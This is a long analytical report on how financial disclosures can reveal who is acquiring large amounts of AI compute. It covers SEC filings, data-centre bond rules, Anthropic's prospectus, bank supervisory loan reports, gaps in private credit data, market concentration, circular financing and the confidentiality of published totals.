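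Meta announced both the lease and the guarantee for Hyperion, so "concealment" is too strong a word. But an investor has to piece together the joint venture, the lease and the guarantee to see what Meta has promised. In May 2026, Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, called for clear disclosure of data-centre financing. She said investors benefit when they can understand how a "single transaction ties together", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing* (2026).

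### The SEC staff letter on data-centre bonds

On 29 July 2026, SEC staff removed some uncertainty about data-centre securitisation, another way to pay for data centres. In these deals, a special-purpose vehicle owns one or more working data centres, sells bonds to investors and repays them from the centres' earnings. The law firm Latham & Watkins, which has advised on nearly all such deals since 2018, told the SEC that the deals had raised more than $50 billion. It asked the staff to confirm that the bonds are not "asset-backed securities", a category with extra rules that Congress and the SEC introduced after the 2008 financial crisis.

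The legal definition of asset-backed securities covers those backed by a "self-liquidating financial asset", such as a loan or a lease, whose cash flow provides most of the payments to investors. Since 1992 the SEC has taken "self-liquidating" to mean that the asset turns into cash within a finite time. A mortgage does this because it ends once the borrower has repaid it, whereas a data centre remains after the bondholders are repaid and may have gained value. Akin's *SEC Staff Guidance Clarifies the Exchange Act ABS Analysis* (2026) adds that repayment depends on running the site well, including its power and cooling, and on finding and keeping customers.

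The staff accepted this argument in a few short paragraphs, according to Corso (2026), in *Latham Secures SEC Relief For Data Center Securitizations*. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations* (2026) lists four requirements that companies no longer need to follow for these bonds:

- **Risk retention:** the company behind the deal must keep at least 5% of the credit risk. In data-centre deals it typically keeps 30% or more.
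- **Rule 192:** those who arrange the deal may not make trades that would put them in a material conflict of interest with investors.
- **Rule 15Ga-1:** companies must periodically disclose demands to buy back assets that turned out not to be as promised.
- **Rule 15Ga-2:** companies must disclose outside due-diligence reports at least five business days before the first sale.

The last two are disclosure rules, and they apply to private sales as well as public ones. A Rule 15Ga-2 report could therefore reveal a data-centre bond several days before investors bought it, even if the bond had no public prospectus. Losing this disclosure probably matters little for compute monitoring, since neither rule requires disclosure of how many chips a site holds or who uses them. Akin also reports that some sponsors had already concluded that the rules didn't apply to their deals, and Dechert describes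 the staff as endorsing a view of how these deals work. Investors and rating agencies may still ask for the same information privately.

The letter gives the SEC staff's view on the facts Latham presented and has "no legal force or effect", as quoted in The Next Web's *The SEC staff agreed data centre securitisation sits outside Dodd-Frank risk retention*. Laws against fraud still apply to these bonds.

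It also doesn't settle how the SEC would treat bonds backed by chips. The Next Web notes that Latham's letter mentions buildings, power, cooling and land but not chips. Akin warns that many GPU financings depend on leases and the equipment's resale value, which may make them asset-backed securities. In Anthropic's June deal, five years of rent repay the debt on the racks, which will probably be worth much less by then. This arrangement looks more like a self-liquidating lease than data centre financing does, but the rules for asset-backed securities would apply only if the vehicle's debt were securities rather than ordinary loans.

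### Unlisted labs and Anthropic's prospectus

A private company generally doesn't have to file these reports, so outsiders learn about its contracts mainly from its own announcements, the press and its listed partners. For example, Amazon's quarterly report records $8 billion invested in Anthropic from 2023 to 2025 through convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares). According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the report also mentions a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering computing power. A reader could infer from this that Amazon was supplying Anthropic in stages.

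Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. Broadcom arranged the chip lease on 8 June. The debt that Anthropic's rent has to repay was more than seven times the company's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. A listed company of Anthropic's size would almost certainly have had to report the lease by 12 June. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, 20 weeks after the deal.

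Anthropic's prospectus is far more detailed than the accounts of a hyperscaler that buys similar amounts of computing power. It gives Anthropic's minimum payments to individual suppliers and the terms on which it can leave some of the contracts, including when. It also discloses that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Securities filings can occasionally contain direct information about a training run, because product delays matter to investors. But the prospectus does not give the computing capacity in gigawatts or divide it between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

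Even with this much detail, readers reached very different totals for Anthropic's commitments. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts a "$441 billion asterisk" on the business, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) estimates compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The New York Times counted up to $807 billion, including arrangements whose cost depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver, and Observer put total purchases and leases at $900.9 billion. A government that wanted to compare labs would have to ask each one separately for the minimum it must pay and the maximum it might pay.

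The minimum matters more to investors because Anthropic must pay for its computing power even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The maximum is at least as useful for estimating how large a model Anthropic could train.

Anthropic planned to list on Nasdaq in the week of 16 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so for now its compute contracts will remain visible mainly in its partners' filings.

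A listed lab must report regularly, but as it grows, a contract of a given size becomes less likely to meet the relative test. A $5 billion contract would have equaled 109% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but only 11% of its annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which was about $46 billion. Buying computing power is also part of a lab's ordinary business, and a lab with several large suppliers could argue that it doesn't substantially depend on any one of them. The first prospectus may therefore remain the best public description of Anthropic's individual contracts.

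Later reports may also become less frequent. An SEC proposal from May 2026 would let companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report. If the time allowed for preparing each report stayed the same, a compute contract that a lab signed in January could first appear in its accounts in August instead of May. Another proposal would give all newly listed companies at least five years of lighter requirements, which could apply to labs of any size. SEC Chair Paul Atkins wants materiality to be the only standard for disclosure, and his staff are reviewing the existing requirements line by line, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026).

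## What lenders report to financial supervisors

Banks give their supervisors confidential details of individual loans, whether or not the borrower is a listed company. Supervisors use the data to judge whether a bank could survive if its borrowers failed. A lender may therefore have to report a loan for an AI project even when the lab that will use its chips has nothing to disclose to investors.

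### Four reports with different triggers

The Federal Reserve runs stress tests to estimate how much the largest US banking groups would lose in a severe recession. For these tests, the banks file form FR Y-14Q, which lists every corporate loan or credit line above $1 million. These banks hold over 85% of US banking assets, according to the *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities.

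The Shared National Credit programme covers loans of at least $100 million that three or more supervised lenders share. The Fed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, run it together. In 2018, they raised the threshold from $20 million. The bank that administers the loan reports it for the whole group.

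AnaCredit, the European Central Bank's loan register, has a much lower threshold. A euro-area bank must report its loans to a company once that company has borrowed, or could draw, a total of €25,000 from it.

The large-exposures rule uses a threshold relative to the lender's Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses first. Under the international Basel standard, a bank must report its exposure to a borrower, or to a group of connected borrowers, once it reaches 10% of this capital. The exposure generally may not exceed 25%. The largest US banking groups instead report their 50 biggest counterparties.

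| Report | Trigger | Who reports | Main contents | Timing | Who sees individual entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR Y-14Q, corporate loans | Over $1 million | US banking groups in the stress tests, generally those with at least $100 billion in assets | Borrower, guarantor, industry, purpose, collateral, amounts committed and drawn | Quarterly, after about seven weeks | The Fed and other bank supervisors |
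| Shared National Credit | $100 million, shared by three supervised lenders | Bank administering the loan | Borrower, industry, purpose, rating, each lender's share | Quarterly for the largest reporters | The Fed, OCC and FDIC |
| AnaCredit | €25,000 per borrower | Euro-area banks | About 90 items, including the borrower, its parent, guarantors and collateral | Monthly, after about six weeks | Euro-area central banks and bank supervisors |
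| Large exposures, euro area | 10% of Tier 1 capital, or €300 million in larger groups' reports | Banks | Borrower or connected group, exposure before and after guarantees | Quarterly, after about six weeks | The bank's supervisors |
| Large exposures, US | 50 largest counterparties | Largest banking groups | Much the same | Quarterly, after about six weeks | The Fed |

AI projects are far too large to fall below the size thresholds for these reports. At $50,000 per installed H100, $1 million buys 20 chips and €25,000 buys about half of one. Whether a supervisor learns of an AI loan depends much more on who lends the money and what details the lender must report than on the loan's size.

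The reports also arrive late. A loan that a bank signs on 2 October first appears in the FR Y-14Q for the end of December, which reaches the Fed in the second half of February. The same loan would be in AnaCredit by about mid-December.

Later reports on a loan may be more useful than the first, because FR Y-14Q and AnaCredit show separately the amount the bank has promised and the amount the borrower has drawn. If lenders release money as chips arrive, as in Anthropic's June 2026 deal, a rise in the drawn amount from $200 million to $1 billion would suggest that about $800 million of equipment had arrived between reports.

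### A $10 billion loan in the reports

Suppose a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) in Texas borrows $10 billion to buy AI servers, which it rents to an AI lab for five years. A chip maker guarantees part of the debt, as Broadcom did for Anthropic's racks. Six lenders sign a single loan agreement. One of them is a euro-area bank, which lends directly from its head office.

| Lender | Share | Tier 1 capital | FR Y-14Q | Shared National Credit | AnaCredit | Large exposures |
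|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead US bank | $2.5 billion | $200 billion | Yes | Yes, and files for the group | No | Only if among its top 50 |
| Second large US bank | $1.5 billion | $100 billion | Yes | Yes | No | Only if among its top 50 |
| Regional US bank | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | No | Yes | No | No |
| Euro-area bank | $1.5 billion | $12 billion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private credit fund | $2.5 billion | | No | Yes | No | No |
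| US life insurer | $1.5 billion | | No | Yes | No | No |
| Total reported | $10 billion | | $4 billion | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | At least $1.5 billion |

Only the Shared National Credit data contain the whole loan, and whether they do depends on how the loan is structured. If the fund and the insurer signed a separate agreement with the SPV, the lead bank would report only $6 billion. If two banks and four funds made the loan, there would be too few supervised lenders for the programme to cover it.

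The regional bank has risked 10% of its capital on the project, while the two large American banks have each risked 1.5% or less. But the regional bank is too small to have to file either FR Y-14Q or the US large-exposures report, although older limits on lending to one borrower still apply to it.

Adding the four totals would give at least $17 billion for a $10 billion loan. To avoid this, supervisors need a common identifier for the borrower and the loan agreement.

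The fund and the insurer also report to their own regulators. The fund's manager files a confidential form with the SEC that mostly contains totals for each fund. American insurers publish yearly lists of the bonds they own, so anyone could find the SPV's name there if the insurer's share was a bond.

### Finding the tenant behind the borrower

All four reports list the SPV as the borrower. FR Y-14Q has fields for a guarantor and for another company whose finances the bank relies on for repayment. The chip maker would appear as guarantor. The bank might enter the lab in the other field, or it might treat the SPV's rental income as the source of repayment and leave the lab out. AnaCredit identifies the SPV's parent, which is whoever invested in the SPV, not the lab that rents its servers.

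The large-exposures rule is the most likely to connect the SPV with the lab. Under the Basel standard, two borrowers can count as connected if one depends financially on the other, even if neither owns the other. The standard's example is a property owner and a tenant who pays a significant part of the rent. Our SPV gets all its income from the lab, so the euro-area bank should treat the two as connected and add any loan it has made to the lab to its exposure to the SPV.

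However, a bank has to look for this kind of dependence only when its exposure to one borrower exceeds 5% of its Tier 1 capital, which is $10 billion for the lead bank. If the bank lent $2.5 billion to each of ten separately owned SPVs that all rented to the same lab, it would have $25 billion, or 12.5% of its capital, at risk from that lab's failure. Each SPV would account for only 1.25%, so the rule would not require the bank to look for the common tenant, though a careful bank would.

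No standard field identifies AI computing power. The American industry code for computing infrastructure covers ordinary web hosting as well as AI clusters, and a bank might instead classify an SPV as a lessor of buildings or equipment. Collateral categories are also too broad to distinguish a rack of AI chips from other machinery.

Searching a loan register by name would identify only some of these borrowers. AI XPV Platform, the vehicle in Anthropic's June deal, has "AI" in its name. But the Hyperion joint venture issued its bonds as Beignet, a name that someone searching for data centres would probably not recognise as relevant.

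### The gap in private credit data

Loans from funds and insurers are harder to trace than bank loans. The FSB estimates that private credit totaled $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024, with about $1 trillion of it in the United States. It defines private credit narrowly, as direct lending by non-banks to medium-sized companies. Financing for a $27 billion Meta campus hardly fits that definition, so the estimate may leave out some of the largest AI deals.

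AI-related companies accounted for 34% of private credit deals in 2025, compared with an average of 17% over the previous five years, according to OECD figures cited by the FSB. These figures cover new deals, not all outstanding private credit, and the average fund still has little money in the sector. Loans to AI companies have similar interest margins and maturities to other private credit loans, but are generally larger.

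The FSB also cites a private-sector projection that private credit will supply $800 billion of the $2.9 trillion spent on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2028. If the projection is right, more than a quarter of the spending will come from lenders who file none of the loan-by-loan reports described above.

Supervisors don't know exactly how much banks lend to these funds. National authorities gave the FSB figures that add up to about $220 billion, including unused credit lines. Estimates from commercial data range from $270 billion to $500 billion. The official figures are incomplete because the euro area's came from 12 banks and left out unused credit lines, and British staff classified the loans by hand and probably missed some.

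Suppose the private credit fund in the example borrowed $1 billion of its $2.5 billion share from the lead bank. The lead bank would then have $3.5 billion at stake in the project. It would report the extra $1 billion in FR Y-14Q as a loan to the fund, with nothing to connect it to the SPV. US supervisors can't reliably count all loans to private credit funds, because the form has no category for them and staff have to find them by matching names.

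European fund managers report only the five largest instruments each fund trades in, so a fund with 60 loans could leave 55 of them unnamed. Many loans also lack a standard identifier, so it is difficult to work out how much one borrower owes to several funds. The reports generally cover only the first layer of investment. If a fund owned a stake in a holding company that owned an SPV holding AI chips, its report would cover only the stake in the holding company.

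According to the FSB, about half of the companies that borrow from private credit funds also have a relationship with a bank, usually a credit line. If a lab borrowed $3 billion from funds and took a $50 million credit line from a large US bank, the bank would name the lab in its FR Y-14Q report to the Fed, but the Fed could not tell from that entry alone how much the funds had lent.

Such gaps matter to lenders as well as governments. When the car-parts maker First Brands and the car lender Tricolor failed in 2025, some banks had lent both to the failed companies and to funds exposed to them. Several of these links became fully clear only after the defaults. Off-balance-sheet borrowing had also made it hard for any one lender to work out how much some of the failed companies owed in total.

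The FSB proposes a common set of measures for private credit, including how much of it goes to the largest sectors of the economy. These figures could show a growing concentration in technology, but they would not separate lending for AI chips from lending to software companies.

### The OCC's warning

American supervisors became more worried about data-centre lending during 2026. The OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective Fall 2025* (2025) had listed data centres among the few kinds of construction project for which demand was still growing. On 13 November 2026 the OCC warned that banks financing the AI buildout faced credit risks from opaque funding arrangements, hardware that loses value quickly and opposition to data-centre projects (Hill, 2026, Law360).

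In its regular risk report, released a day earlier, the OCC called credit risk in banks' loan portfolios modest overall, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Flags Credit, Market, Compliance and Operational Risks* (2026). Both can be true because AI loans may be a small part of the average bank's lending and still be dangerous for the banks that have made a lot of them.

Fast depreciation is the risk that existing reports handle worst. Suppose an SPV buys chips for $1.25 billion with a $1 billion loan that it repays evenly over five years, and the chips lose 35% of their value each year. After two years, the SPV owes $600 million, but the chips are worth only about $530 million. Supervisors can check for this shortfall if they know the collateral is AI chips, but if they know only that it is "equipment", they might assume it will keep its value for much longer.

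Political opposition can stop a project before it earns anything. According to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on new data centres of 20 megawatts or more in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a $550 million project. The same article, citing the Financial Times, reports that banks are reaching their internal limits on concentrated risk. JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG spent months trying to spread parts of a $38 billion loan package for Oracle-linked data centres among other lenders.

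Some banks also pay investors to bear part of the losses on a loan while the loan stays on the bank's books. If the lead bank in the example bought protection against the first $250 million of losses, its corporate loan row would still show a $2.5 billion loan. The investors covering those first losses might be private credit funds, possibly ones that had borrowed from the same bank.

Supervisors can request a one-off count of data-centre loans without changing any reporting form. That would be the quickest response to the OCC's concerns, but British experience with private credit suggests the results would be rough. The Fed's November total for large banks' AI exposure doesn't show how much of that exposure depends on the resale value of chips.

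### Adding a marker for AI compute

A supervisor could instead add a marker to the loan reports to show whether a loan pays for AI chips or a data centre built to house them. For loans that do, the bank would also report the main tenant, the site's power capacity and, if the chips were collateral, their total processing performance. In the $10 billion example, the supervisor could then connect the SPV to the lab without having to guess from a name.

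Banks would object to the extra work, which depends mostly on the threshold. If the threshold were $1 million, banks would have to confirm that thousands of borrowers such as dental practices and car dealers had not bought AI clusters. If it were $100 million, the list of loans to check would be short. If 30 banks had 150 qualifying loans each and spent three hours a year on each loan, the total would be 13,500 hours. That is nearly three times what BIS expected its 2024 reporting rule to take, but only 450 hours per bank. Lenders who accept chips as collateral should already know most of the answers.

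A good first step would be to add a marker for AI compute loans to the Shared National Credit data. The reporting threshold is already $100 million, and one bank could report the marker for all the lenders on a loan. FR Y-14Q would need the same marker to cover loans from only one or two large banks.

General corporate loans are harder to classify. If Microsoft borrowed $10 billion and spent $15 billion on chips and $20 billion on everything else that year, its bank could not tell how much of the loan had paid for chips. The marker should therefore cover only loans to a specific project and loans secured on its equipment or rent. It would miss much of the hyperscalers' spending, but it would cover the SPVs that are hardest to connect to a lab through other records.

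A more serious objection is that borrowers who wanted secrecy could move to private credit. If a fund charged one percentage point more than a bank, a borrower would pay an extra $100 million a year on a $10 billion loan. That would discourage most companies, but not a state-backed buyer with something to hide. A marker would also create a list of large AI sites and their tenants, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to steal.

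The strongest case for the marker is that it would help bank supervisors add up a bank's exposure to one tenant and find loans that could exceed the value of their collateral. A government could justify the cost on those grounds even if no AI agency ever saw the data.

### Who else may use the data

US law gives bank supervisors some freedom to share confidential information with other government agencies. The OCC's rules let it do so when an agency needs the information for its official duties, and the Fed can also share such information. Under a federal statute, a bank supervisor that passes information to another federal agency does not lose its legal right to keep that information confidential. The main privacy law on federal requests for financial information protects only individuals and small partnerships, so it would not protect an SPV organised as a company.

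The Fed or OCC could therefore lawfully answer a BIS request about a particular loan, for example if BIS suspected that the borrower planned to move chips to China, but neither would have to. BIS can also demand records directly from a lender in an export investigation, but it first has to know which lender to ask.

Routinely sending data on every AI loan to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would be harder to defend. The Fed collects the FR Y-14Q for stress tests, and US law requires an agency to tell respondents why it wants the information and how it will use it. If the Fed began sending the data to BIS every quarter, banks could argue that it had turned a stress-test form into an export-control report. Congress could settle the matter, as could a new rule that stated both purposes.

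An AI safety agency would have a weaker claim to loan records than BIS. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, has tested frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. It could argue that knowing who is about to obtain a large cluster helps it plan tests, but a bank supervisor might reasonably doubt that the center needs a lab's loan records to carry out its official duties. Sharing totals that identify no borrower or bank would raise few legal problems. The totals would show how fast lending for AI was growing, but not which lab the center should contact.

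European law is stricter. Bank supervisors there may use confidential information only for their supervisory duties and may share it only with the kinds of authority listed in the law, such as those that supervise financial markets or deal with failing banks. The list includes neither the EU's AI Office nor export-licensing authorities. The law makes an exception for criminal cases and lets supervisors release totals that don't identify a bank. Separate rules on statistical secrecy limit the use of AnaCredit data mainly to central banking, financial supervision and approved research. Giving an AI agency regular access would require new legislation.

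Even financial authorities have trouble sharing such data with one another. For its private credit report, the FSB asked its members to break down bank lending to private credit funds by loan type. It marked the US entry as subject to "sharing restrictions".

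## How concentration among a few firms changes what is caught and published

A few companies buy most of the world's AI computing power, so a regulator can record most of the spending by asking only those companies. It may still miss a smaller buyer that can train a large model. Concentration also limits what a government can publish, because a total can reveal what one firm spent.

### Who spends, who owns and who uses

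Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet spent $207 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. Most of the money went on chips and server sites, and the four could spend $740 billion over the whole year. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion of this, Alphabet $200 billion and Microsoft $170 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*.

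The ranking of the biggest spenders can change quickly. SpaceX planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in its Colossus data centres in 2027. A government that named the four biggest spenders of 2026 could therefore leave out one of the biggest of 2027.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to estimates by Epoch AI. These estimates credit a technology company with some computing power that it owns jointly with outside investors, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google has the largest share, around 25% of all the computing power sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of this comes from its own TPUs. Google's TPUs therefore make up about 19% of the total, and a reporting duty that applied only to Nvidia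 would miss all of them.

Most of the biggest users of AI chips are not among the biggest owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceX's lab 0.6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. A list of the five largest owners would include Google and Meta but leave out the other three.

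Nvidia's data-centre customers seem to be becoming more varied. Nvidia (2026) now divides them into "Hyperscale", meaning public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and everyone else. Hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre sales in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That was 56%, down from 69% a year earlier. But some neoclouds in the other group rent their chips to hyperscalers, so control over the chips may have spread less than sales did.

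Nvidia also reports the revenue shares of its largest direct customers, because an accounting rule requires this for customers that provide at least 10% of revenue. Three of them accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of revenue in the same quarter, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026). In the previous six months, three had accounted for 16%, 15% and 13%, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). These unnamed customers may be server builders that supply several cloud companies, so it is hard to tell from the percentages how concentrated the final buyers are.

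Cloud companies can be just as dependent on one customer. In January 2026, Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of orders from business customers.

### Coverage of spending and coverage of buyers

A reporting trigger's coverage is the share it captures of what a regulator wants to see. A regulator can measure coverage by spending or by number of buyers, and the two measures give very different results in a concentrated market.

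In a hypothetical market, four companies each spend $150 billion a year on AI computing, ten each spend $10 billion and a hundred each spend $0.5 billion. The three groups spend $600 billion, $100 billion and $50 billion respectively, for a total of $750 billion.

| Who must report | Reporters | Share of spending | Share of buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four largest, by name | 4 | 80% | 3.5% |
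| Anyone spending over $1 billion a year | 14 | 93% | 12% |
| Anyone spending over $100 million a year | 114 | 100% | 100% |

A $1 billion threshold looks excellent for measuring the industry's total spending or borrowing, because the hundred smallest buyers add only 7% to the total and covering them would multiply the number of reports by eight. But both the threshold and the list of four miss all hundred of those buyers.

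Each small buyer accounts for 0.07% of the market. With $0.5 billion, it could buy 10,000 H100s at $50,000 each and do 10^26 operations in a little under ten months. If it rented chips at $1.80 per chip-hour instead, it could afford four runs of that size. Its market share is small because the four largest buyers spend so much, and that share has no bearing on what it can train.

Coverage measured by spending can rise even when a regulator learns nothing new. If the four largest companies doubled their spending to $300 billion each and other companies' spending stayed the same, a list of those four would cover 89% of the market instead of 80%. The list would still omit a hundred companies that could each train a large model. An agency should therefore report its coverage by number of buyers as well as by spending, and for frontier training it should count the buyers able to afford a run of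 a given size.

The four largest companies could still help a regulator find the small ones. If all hundred rented their chips from the four, and the four had to report their customers as well as their own purchases, the regulator could identify every buyer in the market from four reports. Concentration helps a regulator much more when the large firms report as sellers. The regulator would still miss buyers who got their chips from someone else, such as a dealer in used servers.

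### Checking sellers against buyers

When there are few sellers and few buyers, a regulator can compare what sellers say they delivered with what buyers say they received. Three chip makers and 14 large buyers form only 42 pairs, which a small team could check every quarter.

Suppose a chip maker reports delivering 200,000 chips to a server builder. The server builder reports sending 120,000 of them to cloud company A, 50,000 to cloud company B and 10,000 to a dealer, which leaves 20,000 in its warehouse. A reports receiving 120,000, but B reports only 46,000. The regulator now needs to follow up on the 4,000 chips missing from B's report and find out who the dealer's customers are.

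The missing chips may still be in transit or waiting to be installed. Epoch AI notes that chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, and that it can take weeks or months after the final delivery to get a cluster running. A regulator that compared only one quarter's figures would therefore find many false discrepancies. It would do better to compare running totals or ask for serial numbers, and to investigate chips still missing after two quarters.

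Tax collection is good evidence that this kind of check works. The Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans fail to declare about 6% of income such as dividends and pensions, which banks and other payers also report to it. When few or no other parties report the income, the figure is about 55%. The comparison isn't perfect, since people with this second kind of income often run small businesses that are hard to audit for other reasons, but the gap is very large.

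The check fails if both sides leave out the same deal. A smuggler and a dishonest dealer both have a reason to do so, whereas Nvidia and Microsoft each keep audited accounts that would contradict a false report. The check is also weaker when the buyer designs its own chips, as Amazon does with Trainium. Amazon's report of how many Trainium chips it had installed would need to be compared with the records of the factories that made them.

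Dollar amounts are less reliable than chip counts for these comparisons. When Epoch AI allocates Nvidia's chips to their owners, it adjusts for the lower prices that hyperscalers pay. If a hyperscaler paid 10% less than the $50,000 per chip in the earlier examples, a $1 billion order would contain about 22,000 chips instead of 20,000.

### Projects that disappear inside a large company

A training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s. A neocloud with 40,000 chips would have to commit 80% of them, and its lenders and other customers would notice. The same cluster is only 2% of the compute Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind was using at the end of 2025.

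Outside estimates are too rough to reveal a project of that size. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for DeepMind runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a gap equal to 48 such clusters. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. If Google moved 32,000 chips from advertising to a training run, it would not sign a contract, pay an invoice or take out a loan, so there would be no transaction to report.

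Even the published totals for a large company's spending can differ by the price of a cluster. Asianet Newsable puts Amazon's capital spending for the third quarter of 2026 at $77.3 billion and Finance.ua puts it at $75.8 billion, probably because they define spending slightly differently. The $1.5 billion difference would buy about 30,000 H100s. Amazon also spent about $20 billion more that quarter than analysts had expected. Investors sold the shares in response, but they couldn't tell from the total which projects had cost the extra money.

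Renting makes the user harder to find, especially when one cloud company rents from another. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft gets some of its computing power from neoclouds and rents it to customers. A group of chips might then pass from Nvidia to a server builder, a neocloud, Microsoft and finally an AI lab. The first three companies could file accurate, matching reports without naming the lab. To identify the user, a rule would have to require each company in the chain to name its customer, down to the one that runs the software.

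That last step can also be ambiguous, because cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as their own products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the computing power behind these sales, while OpenAI, at least before 2026, did not. The choice of how to count these arrangements may change the estimate for a developer by 10% to 25%. For Anthropic, this would be 120,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents, or several large clusters. However, the developer may be unable to switch these chips to research, so a regulator interested in training could reasonably record them separately.

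### Circular financing

In November 2026, Fed Governor Michael Barr gave a cumulative figure of more than $100 billion for circular financing, in which suppliers invest in their own customers. He called the amounts relatively small for the investors but "critical" for the companies that receive them, Asianet Newsable reports.

Nvidia alone held $109.7 billion of investments in other companies on 25 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). This doesn't contradict Barr, because Nvidia's figure is the recorded value of the holdings, which can be far more than it paid for them, and includes companies that are neither labs nor cloud start-ups.

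The same money can enter the records more than once. In a hypothetical example, a chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI lab. The lab pays the $10 billion to a cloud company for computing power. The cloud company spends $8 billion of it on chips from the chip maker and keeps the rest for electricity, staff and profit.

All three deals are real, and under a $100 million threshold the companies would have to report each of them. The deals total $28 billion, but only $8 billion of that paid for chips, enough for 160,000 H100s at $50,000 each. Dividing the full $28 billion by the price of a chip would give 560,000. Even someone who left out the investment would count the same chips twice, once when the lab rents them and once when the cloud company buys them.

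To avoid this, a regulator should keep separate totals for investments, rentals and purchases. Purchases show how much computing power exists, rentals show who can use it, and investments show who will lose money if the lab fails. Giving each group of chips an identifier that appears in both the purchase and rental reports also helps.

The three reports are also poor evidence of demand. The chip maker can show $8 billion in sales, the cloud company a $10 billion customer and the lab a large new cluster before any member of the public has paid for anything. In the extracts published by Richter, Barr says the smaller companies will eventually have to replace their suppliers' money with revenue from paying customers. The consulting firm Bain & Company estimates that paying for the computing power needed by 2030 will take about $2 trillion in new yearly AI revenue, according to an opinion article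 in Capital Ethiopia (2026).

In practice, the money is rarely this easy to trace. If the lab also earned $20 billion from its own customers, it would pay the cloud company from a bank account that mixed this revenue with the chip maker's investment, and nobody could say which dollars had come from the chip maker. Barr's total therefore measures investments between companies that also trade with each other, not the amount of money that returned to the investor.

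Barr also described suppliers' guarantees of resale value as an indirect form of circular financing. Broadcom's guarantees for Anthropic's racks fit this description, and a regulator searching only for equity investments would miss them. Nvidia also has conditional agreements worth up to $32 billion with customers that rent out AI computing power. Libnanews reports that some of these agreements may shrink or end if the financing falls through or the equipment never enters service. A regulator should record such amounts as maximums and update them.

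### When a total gives away a company's secret

Statistical agencies collect confidential figures from companies and publish totals. US law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything that would identify the data a particular business supplied. Leaving out names isn't always enough, because a large contributor can subtract its own figure from the total to closely estimate a rival's.

Suppose in one US state company A spends $20 billion on AI data centres, company B spends $9 billion and all others together spend $1 billion. The government publishes a total of $30 billion. B subtracts its own $9 billion and knows that A spent at most $21 billion, which is only 5% above A's actual spending.

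Many agencies use a test called the p-percent rule to prevent this. The agency takes the total and subtracts the two largest contributions. It withholds the total if the remainder is less than p percent of the largest contribution:

total − largest − second largest < (p ÷ 100) × largest

If p is 10, the remainder in the example would have to be at least $2 billion. It is only $1 billion, so the agency would withhold the total. If the other companies had spent $3 billion, the total would be $32 billion and B's best guess for A would be $23 billion, which is 15% too high, so the agency could publish the total. It would usually keep the value of p secret, because a company that knew p could make a better guess.

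Withholding one figure in a table often requires withholding another. If the agency published the national total and the figures for 49 states, anyone could work out the missing one. The agency would have to withhold at least one more state's figure, even if that figure was harmless on its own.

Gaps in published data are common in industries with few producers. The US Geological Survey replaces some production figures with a "W", for withheld. It has done this for primary magnesium, which for years came from a single company in Utah.

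A national total for AI spending would probably pass the test. In the invented market of 114 buyers, $450 billion remains after subtracting the two largest buyers' spending, far above the $15 billion required when p is 10. But the breakdowns most useful for monitoring, such as spending by state, type of chip or month, could fail. For example, the figure for a state where Meta was building the only large campus would have to be left blank.

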